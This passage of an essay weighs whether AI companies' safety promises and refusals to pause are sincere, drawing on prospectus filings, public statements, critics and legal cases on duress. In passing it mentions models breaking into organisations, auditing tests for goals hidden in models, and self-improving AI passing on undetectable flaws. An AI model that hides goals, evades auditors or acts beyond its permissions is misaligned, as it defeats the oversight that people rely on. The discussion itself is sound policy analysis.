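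Real companies also come in more than two kinds. Suppose that 40% of developers are sincere, 40% are profit-driven, and 20% are sincere but have nervous lawyers, who warn that shareholders could sue over any published promise the company later broke. If 70% of this last group refuse to publish their conditions, a refusal raises the probability that a developer is profit-driven from 40% to 59%, which is a substantial change but far from proof. If the same lawyers then advise against three more disclosures, those refusals add little evidence because they have the same cause.

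### When would Anthropic stop?

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This was a reply to the charge that Anthropic would carry on whatever the danger. But writing it required no sacrifice, and a chief executive who cared only about profit could have written it too.

Amodei's promise would be much better evidence if he had explained what could change his mind. He attaches no test to it, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice that AI couldn't be built safely, or why he would then stop.

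Under the conditions Anthropic has published, the two delays in its current Responsible Scaling Policy depend partly on what its competitors have built or how well they protect it, and the pause it offered in June depends on other developers stopping too. In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, but he thinks it matters that several people, including the chief executive and the trustees, can veto large advances in capability.

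Amodei's belief would be hard to test. No experiment could show that AI can never be built safely, and after any failure a company can decide that it needs better safeguards and another year. Anthropic concluded roughly that when its models broke into three organisations. This was reasonable, but the company could conclude the same after every incident until one was too serious to recover from.

A usable condition would therefore name something observable. For example, outside evaluators could hide a harmful goal in each of ten test models and ask Anthropic's researchers to find them. If the researchers found fewer than nine, the company would train nothing more capable until they could find at least that many. Anthropic has already run a smaller exercise of this kind. In 2025, three of four teams found the objective that their colleagues had hidden in a model. Failing such a test would be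 a good reason to stop, though passing it wouldn't prove that a much more capable model was safe.

Publishing a condition like this is close to the easy step in the example. Anthropic's failure to do so should count against it, though by less than the 80% suggests. The company has learned that its danger tests can give unclear results, so it has an honest reason to be wary of committing to a number. It may also be working on one. Not having published a condition is different from refusing to, and we can be more confident that a company is refusing when people have publicly asked for one and allowed time for an answer.

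### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has described its plans to the public and to investors, whose interests differ. In September, Amodei told the public that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Six weeks later, the company filed its prospectus.

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, giving Anthropic a potential advantage over its competitors. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* quotes a claim that the company's faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone and thinks it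 plays down both the danger and what the company would give up for safety.

But Anthropic did tell investors about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". In another passage, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, it warned that using AI in its own research could make its models improve faster than its safety work.

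David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. This is a fair description, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic wants to race. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of before selling shares, partly because warnings help protect them if investors sue. A profit-driven developer would therefore have included the warnings too, and even a sincere one would have advertised its advantages to raise the money it needed to stay at the frontier.

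The public and investor statements do not flatly contradict each other either. In a passage of the November essay that Häggström quotes, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, developers have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing data-filtering code. At the other, an AI would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei says would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic can consistently boast about the first and oppose the second. But Claude already writes most of the company's code, so Anthropic's present work lies somewhere in between. A company that expects to beat its rivals by moving along this scale has an incentive to set the point where it must stop as far along as possible.

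If Anthropic told the two audiences different things about its plans, the prospectus is usually the safer guide, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But Anthropic went a little further than its prospectus suggested. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone, yet five weeks after filing it, Anthropic announced a delay and a 14-day waiting period that no competitor had agreed to match. This is evidence in Anthropic's favour, though it would be stronger if the company had announced the delay before selling the shares, when bad news could still have lowered the price.

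### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time the Center wrote its newsletter about the listing.

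The Center charged that Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause alone, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The prospectus and the February policy support the first two charges. Mint reports that the third concerns bills in California and New York. If the third is true, it may be the most informative, because such laws would restrain Anthropic's rivals too. Even then, a sincere company might ask for changes to a badly written bill, so we would need to know which clauses Anthropic opposed.

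Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply, but a few weeks earlier Amodei had answered similar complaints from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a list from Amodei and one from Calvin.

Amodei lists decisions that he thinks show Anthropic's good faith, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, filtering out biological questions very aggressively, quarrelling with the US military, and supporting limits on chip exports. He concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

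Some of these choices are better evidence than others. Export controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a greedy American developer might well support them (though Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI is ceasing to support them). Refusing the military's demands is harder to explain by greed. The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit idealistic researchers, but the government of its largest market punished it for refusing.

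Calvin's list includes the abandoned pledge and Anthropic's spending on AI-driven research. He also cites a draft bill the company shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". If Anthropic now holds that position, the change is welcome, and the company's next draft bill will show whether it is sincere.

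Calvin's list includes a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If Amodei is right, Anthropic's insistence on being first needs another explanation, and an obvious candidate is that it wants to win.

### OpenAI and Meta

Altman and Brockman made their own promise on the day of Amodei's essay, writing that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose the power to decide their own future because of it. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes the sentence in full.

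OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This is a better condition than Amodei's, under which he would stop if he became convinced that AI could not be made safe. When nobody knows whether the next model is safe, a developer could continue under Amodei's condition but would have to wait under OpenAI's.

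OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI has usefully decided to publish its progress on this measure, even though that information is commercially sensitive. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the thresholds would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

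OpenAI does not yet seem to have named a perplexity, or any other result, at which it would stop. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and says the details will matter a lot. He and Brockman also want the standards to apply to everyone. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes their argument that shared standards would keep cautious developers from suffering "a competitive disadvantage".

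Frontier AI firms have had time to work out the details of a slowdown. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast the capability of frontier AI grows each year. Three and a half years later, there is no such agreement. OpenAI couldn't have made one by itself, and its representatives say they have discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). So we can infer little about OpenAI's sincerity from the lack of an agreement. But it could easily have published the yearly limit it would accept.

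Some people think the companies benefit too much from their own warnings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as in war. An OpenAI spokeswoman responded by citing the company's training pause. That was a better answer than another essay would have been, but the pause followed a security breach, and even a company that cared only about lawsuits might have paused then.

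Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If he thinks each company can manage the danger by itself, his refusal to join a slowdown reflects that belief and need not reflect greed. But then he can't use the protective plea, since he isn't claiming that a terrible danger forces him to stay in the race. His confidence also needs support. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D for safety and found that it lacked "any commitments on monitoring and control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025).

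### Losing the excuse and giving a false reason

We can reject a company's excuse without knowing its motives. If the getaway driver could safely have locked her doors and left the bank robbers behind, she can't plead duress, whether she stayed out of fear, greed or confusion. Likewise, a developer that could have survived a pause can't say that the threat of bankruptcy left it no alternative, even if its founders sincerely believed it did.

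A more serious accusation is that pressure from investors and rivals was never the company's reason for building its models. If it would have built the same models without that pressure, it acted voluntarily by Olsaretti's test, and it cites the pressure only because that explanation sounds better than the true one.

The English Court of Appeal considered mixed motives in *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985). The defendant had smuggled cocaine and said that a criminal organisation had threatened to kill him and his family. He was also heavily in debt, and somebody had threatened to reveal that he was gay. Only the death threats could support a plea of duress. The court held that they did not have to be his only reason for smuggling the drugs, but the plea would fail if he would have done it without them.

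An AI company's motives are at least as mixed. It refused while under pressure, so we can't tell from the refusal alone what it would do without that pressure.

Sometimes the pressure eases, and we can see what a company does. Anthropic raised well over $100 billion in November 2026 and delayed its next model less than two weeks later, as we would expect from a company that had wanted to slow down but couldn't afford to. But Anthropic already had plenty of cash, and a company that feared scaring off investors would also have waited until they had paid before delaying a model. Six weeks is too little time to choose between these explanations. If Anthropic returns to full speed in January with most of that money unspent, it will be harder to believe that lack of money kept it from stopping.

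Whether a developer acts for money may matter to the protective plea, even if the developer really makes the world safer. A court faced a similar question in *R v Dadson* (1850). A constable shot a man who was running away with stolen wood. The law allowed him to shoot an escaping felon, and the man was one, because he had previous convictions for the same offence. But the constable didn't know this when he fired, and the court upheld the constable's conviction.

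Lawyers still argue about whether that was fair to the constable. An AI developer's motive matters in practice because it helps us predict what the company will do next. A developer that reduces risk only because caution is currently profitable will stop when caution becomes unprofitable.

### What evidence would help?

Board minutes would show whether the directors ever considered a pause, a sale or closure, and what they thought the firm would lose by each. Minutes written before a decision are much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, although directors know a court may read them. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect the minutes, and anyone can now buy a share in Anthropic.

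Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more. Much of what we know about OpenAI's board in 2023 comes from testimony in Elon Musk's case. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. If that case gets far enough, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents about whether these companies thought they could stop.

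Former employees can also provide evidence about a firm's priorities. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he found the industry's path unacceptable. Former employees know how their colleagues talked about the race and what happened when someone asked for more time. They are less reliable about the founders' private reasons, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

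Stopping conditions are most useful if a company publishes them before it knows a model's test results. If it tests the model first, it can choose conditions it already knows the model doesn't trigger.

Knowing what prices owners have considered would help us distinguish a wish for money from a wish for power. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a careful buyer offers $250 billion. An owner who refuses might want more money or might distrust the buyer. If he still refused when the same buyer offered $1.5 trillion, greed would be a poor explanation. He might believe that only he can be trusted with the technology, or he might enjoy being in charge. We could learn more by asking whether he would accept a different buyer or give the same powers to an independent trust. OpenAI's statement in 2025 that it was "not for sale" suggests that its directors weren't mainly holding out for a higher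 price, but any of the other explanations could still be true.

Finally, outsiders need to check what a company says about itself, and they need to be free to publish unfavourable findings. They could confirm that the researchers Anthropic has moved to safety work are doing it, or that a model passed a test on the first attempt rather than the fifth. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work, and that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing money or jobs. This is probably exaggerated, but Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so many more organisations may soon depend on their donations. The pledge is some evidence that personal wealth is not their main aim, but it is also a reason to choose evaluators who have not received donations from them and do not hope to receive any.
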